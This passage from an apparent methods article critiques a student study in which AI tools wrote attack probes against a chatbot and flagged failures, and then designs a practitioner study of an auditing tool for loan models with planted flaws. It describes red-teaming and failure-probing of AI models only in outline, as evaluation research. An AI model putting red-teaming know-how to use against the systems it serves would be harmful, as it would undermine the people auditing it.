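This also makes it harder to say how far students deferred to the Detector. It flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 conversations, and students entered the same type of failure in 96% of those. But they may have accepted the Detector's label without agreeing that anything had gone wrong. Only 51 probes counted as successful, and far more should have if students believed the assistant had failed in all those cases. The unedited reports are clearer evidence that students left much of the work to the AI.

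The questionnaire had nine open-ended questions and no rating scales, so it can't measure students' average satisfaction, but the answers suggested explanations for some of the results. Twenty-four students said the Scenario Generator had helped them think of attacks they might not have imagined, while six said it had narrowed their thinking. One wrote that with AI help "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

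The researchers then interviewed four people who worked on responsible AI at or with the same e-commerce platform, and showed them the students' findings on a dashboard. The four disagreed about what to look at first. One started with the most common failures, another put severity before frequency, and a third would escalate privacy and fairness problems however rare they were. Before acting on a finding, they wanted to know what the audit covered, who took part and how the finding was reached. They also wanted to repeat successful attacks after a fix. Some asked how current the AI's attack strategies were, since an outdated attacker could make a model look safer than it is.

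Four people from one company can't establish what practitioners in general need, but their requests are easy to meet. If a tool saves the exact messages, the model version and the reason for the verdict, someone else can check the finding later. A questionnaire given only to the auditors would not have revealed that their reports lacked information the next person needed.

### Who found the failure?

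The HAAC study records that a student found a failure even if the student only pressed a few buttons while the Scenario Generator wrote the probe, the Detector flagged the answer, and the Report Generator described the problem. In the assisted round, 33 of the 71 students sent only AI-written probes.

A study that claims a tool helps people audit models needs to show what the people contributed, especially since GPT-6 Astra found nearly all of Liu and Yang's planted flaws by itself, in a median of 16 minutes per run. The obvious comparison is to run the tool's assistant alone on the same models with the same time limit. If it finds as many failures as people do with its help, and reports no more false ones, the people added nothing that the study could measure.

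People can still add a lot by rejecting bad suggestions. Suppose an assistant suggests ten failures, of which six are real. Submitting all ten does no better than the assistant alone. A person who instead submits five of the real ones and one false one reports one fewer real failure, but cuts the share of false reports from 40% to 17%. Researchers can measure this by logging which suggestions people accept and checking whether each suggestion is real, including the rejected ones.

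Logging where each idea came from is useful, but it doesn't fully explain why success rates differ. In HAAC, AI-written probes succeeded 19.1% of the time. Probes that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in the same round and 4.4% in the round without AI. The students' own rate may have been higher in the assisted round because they learned from the AI's examples, which would be a real benefit. But they also had the Detector in that round, so they may just have been more willing to call an answer a failure.

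### A study with 16 practitioners

Suppose a team has built a tool for auditing models that score loan applications, and the tool includes an AI assistant that suggests possible failures. The team wants to know whether practitioners find more failures with the tool than with the programming notebook they normally use.

**Screening.** The team advertises on a professional mailing list where about 60% of members are practitioners. Applicants say whether they have evaluated a machine-learning model in the past year, then take a short knowledge test during a video call. At the pass rates assumed earlier, the team needs about 31 applicants to get 16 participants, nearly all of them qualified. The team also asks participants how much lending experience they have.

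The team trains two similar models and plants six failures in each. Two affect a group of applicants, two reverse the effect of a factor such as savings, and two add an abrupt jump in risk. Each failure in one model has a counterpart of similar size in the other. At least two of the failures in each model come from altered training data, so that not every failure is a neat rule added to the model's output.

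The team then checks that each planted flaw changes the model's predictions. Liu and Yang had to replace one flaw because the factor they meant to reverse had almost no effect in the original model. They also found before their first run that their tool's error messages could reveal the code that added the flaw.

Four people outside the study try the models first. If they find two or three of the six failures with the notebook, the task is about the right difficulty. If they find none or all six, the study will have little room to show a difference. The team can also rehearse the procedure with simulated participants, using a system like the one in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026). The rehearsal can catch a missing question or a broken analysis script, but it can't predict how real people will do.

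**Order.** Four people follow each of these sequences, which the team assigns at random:

| Group | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool, model A | Notebook, model B |
| 2 | Tool, model B | Notebook, model A |
| 3 | Notebook, model A | Tool, model B |
| 4 | Notebook, model B | Tool, model A |

A moderator from outside the team runs the sessions and doesn't say who built the tool. Each round has ten minutes of practice, 25 minutes of auditing and a five-minute questionnaire. The session takes about an hour and a half, including a short introduction and a closing interview.

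For each finding, participants describe in one sentence which applicants are affected and what the model gets wrong. They then estimate the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the finding will hold on new applications. They can submit up to eight findings per round and must rank them by importance, which discourages long lists of trivial ones. The software records whether the assistant suggested each finding.

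Participants answer the questionnaire's six questions after each round, before discussing anything with the moderator. All the questions except the fifth have five labelled answers, and participants can choose "doesn't apply".

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| 1. How difficult or easy was it to learn to use this software? | Very difficult to very easy |
| 2. How difficult or easy was it to find the applications you wanted to look at? | Very difficult to very easy |
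| 3. How often were you unsure what a chart or table was showing? | Never to very often |
| 4. How much mental effort did this round take? | Very little to a great deal |
| 5. If this model had ten serious failures, how many do you think you would have found? | 0 to 10 |
| 6. If you had had this software for your last audit, how likely would you have been to use it? | Very unlikely to very likely |

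The questions cover different things, so the team doesn't add up the answers. It can compare each person's answer to the fifth question with the share of planted failures that person found.

Before the first session, the team publishes its rules for judging findings and its analysis plan. A reported group counts as a match for a planted one if at least half of the applicants who fit either description fit both (the rule Liu and Yang used) and the report gets the direction of the error right. The team tests all other findings on new applications, with a minimum size set in advance. Two people who don't know which software a finding came from decide any unclear cases.

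The main outcome is the difference in how many planted failures each person finds, which the team analyses with a paired t-test. If those differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, a study of 16 people has about an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 1.1 failures. The margin of error is then about 0.8. The team also reports false findings, calibration and every individual rating, but describes any patterns in them as tentative. For comparison, it runs the assistant alone on both models several times.

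| Result | What the team can claim |
|---|---|
| People clearly find more planted failures with the tool, and no larger share of their reports is false | The tool helps practitioners like these find more failures of these kinds in 25 minutes |
| They find more, but more of their reports are false | The tool increases both; its value depends on how long checking takes |
| They find more but rate the tool as harder to use | The tool helps, but some people may avoid it |
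| The difference is unclear, but ratings favour the tool | Participants preferred the tool; the study doesn't show that it helps them find failures |
| The whole confidence interval lies within one failure of zero | Any average difference is probably smaller than one failure in six |
| Confidence rises, but findings are no more often right | The tool may make people overconfident |
| The assistant alone does as well as people using the tool | The study doesn't show that people improved on the assistant |
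| People clearly find fewer with the tool | The tool gets in the way on this task; the logs may suggest why |

None of these results would show that the tool is as good at finding natural failures as planted ones. The unplanted findings that hold on new applications are some evidence about this, but 16 short audits may not produce many. If the main result is good, the team could give participants the tool for three months, then count how many audits they used it in and how many of its findings led to a fix.
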